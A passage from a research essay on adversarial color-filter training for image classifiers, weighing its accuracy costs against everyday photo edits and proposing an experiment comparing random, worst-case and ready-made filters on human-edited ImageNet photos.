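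A defender also doesn't need to know which edits people make, provided that they all lie in the filter space $\Phi$. Whatever the distribution $P$ of real edits,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim P}\big[L(F_\phi(x))\big]\;\le\;\max_{\phi\in\Phi}L(F_\phi(x))$$

so a network with a low worst-case loss must have a low average loss on real edits too. In practice the guarantee is too weak to be useful. AdvCF training gave 54.0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, so even if the attack had found every failure, the formula would promise only 54% on real edits. An ordinary network probably does much better than that on a mildly brightened photo. Any benefit for everyday edits would have to come from what the network learns along the way, which the formula says nothing about.

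### Why they might hurt

The most obvious danger of filter training is lost accuracy on unedited photos, which matters more here than in defending against attacks. Suppose training made ResNet50's accuracy unaffected by Instagram filters but lowered it by 8.4 points, the drop that AdvCF training caused on CIFAR-10. The network would then be 67.7% accurate on all ImageNet photos. The original network is 76.1% accurate on unfiltered photos and 67.2% on filtered ones, so training would add half a point on filtered photos and subtract 8.4 on unfiltered ones. About 94% of the photos would have to be filtered before training reduced the total number of errors.

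The same training would help with the worst filters, such as Toaster, where it would raise ResNet50's accuracy by 20 points from about 47%. A defender who must handle every filter tolerably well might accept the loss. But Wu's retraining on ordinary filters reached 74.5% on average, and seems a better first choice for anyone who knows which filters to expect.

Worst-case training also teaches the network to resist edits that nobody makes, such as jagged 64-piece curves. Resisting them may leave the network less capacity for telling dog breeds apart.

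Training against one kind of change can also make a network worse at handling another. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) found that networks trained on worst-case pixel noise rely more than ordinary networks on a picture's average color. They were better at guessing the category of a picture reduced to a single color, and color changes lowered their accuracy by a larger and less predictable amount on average. Filter training should have the opposite effect, because it penalizes a network for relying on exact colors. It would then probably lower accuracy on categories that color helps to separate, such as oranges and lemons.

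### An experiment that would decide the question

A useful experiment would start from one ordinary ImageNet network and continue its training in four ways:

1. on unfiltered photos only
2. on photos with random color curves
3. on photos with worst-case color curves from the same filter space
4. on photos with ready-made filters, as Wu and colleagues did

The random curves should be smooth and, on average, change the photos as much as the worst-case curves do. Eight pieces per curve would be enough for both groups, with $\epsilon$ set from the fitted FiveK edits. The fourth group shows whether either kind of color curve is worth the extra effort.

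An equal budget could mean equal numbers of training steps or equal computing time, and the choice could change which method does better. If each worst-case filter takes a ten-step search, the random group can take 11 times as many training steps, with 11 times as many filters, in the same computing time. Researchers should report both comparisons and train each network several times, as Liu and colleagues did, because a difference of a point or two can come from the random start.

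For the test, each of 2,000 labeled ImageNet validation photos would go to five people, who would edit it in their own apps to make a picture they would like to share. The group should include casual users as well as experts, since casual users may prefer bolder effects. Nobody should mention classifiers to them. They would keep the original framing so that cropping doesn't affect the results, and other people would check that each edited photo still matches its label.

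None of the test photos, editors or edits may influence the training or the choice of settings. *ATune* (2026), which presents an automatic retoucher, reports that a rival system was trained on 450 of the 499 FiveK photos in the usual test set. It also reports that retouching models trained on one small collection do worse on photos from elsewhere, so a second test on edits from a different source would be worthwhile.

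The main result would be each network's accuracy on the 10,000 edited photos, compared with its accuracy on the 2,000 originals. If exactly one of two networks is right on 10% of the edited photos, the 95% margin of error for the difference in their accuracy is about 0.6 percentage points if the edits are independent, and about 1.4 points in the worst case, where five edits of a photo give no more information than one. Either margin is small enough to detect a difference that would matter to a defender. The researchers should also count the photos that each network gets right in all five edited versions, because worst-case training might help with rare bad edits without raising average accuracy.

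If the worst-case group beats the random group on human edits and matches it on the originals, the search is worth the extra computation. If the two groups tie, random curves are better because they take less computation. The researchers could also sort the human edits by how well color curves reproduce them. An advantage only on edits with a high $R^2$ would suggest keeping the search but changing the filter space, for example by adding saturation and vignettes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* offers another way to change the space, by learning a model of natural variation from data and searching for worst cases within it. The pairs of original and retouched photos in FiveK could supply the data.
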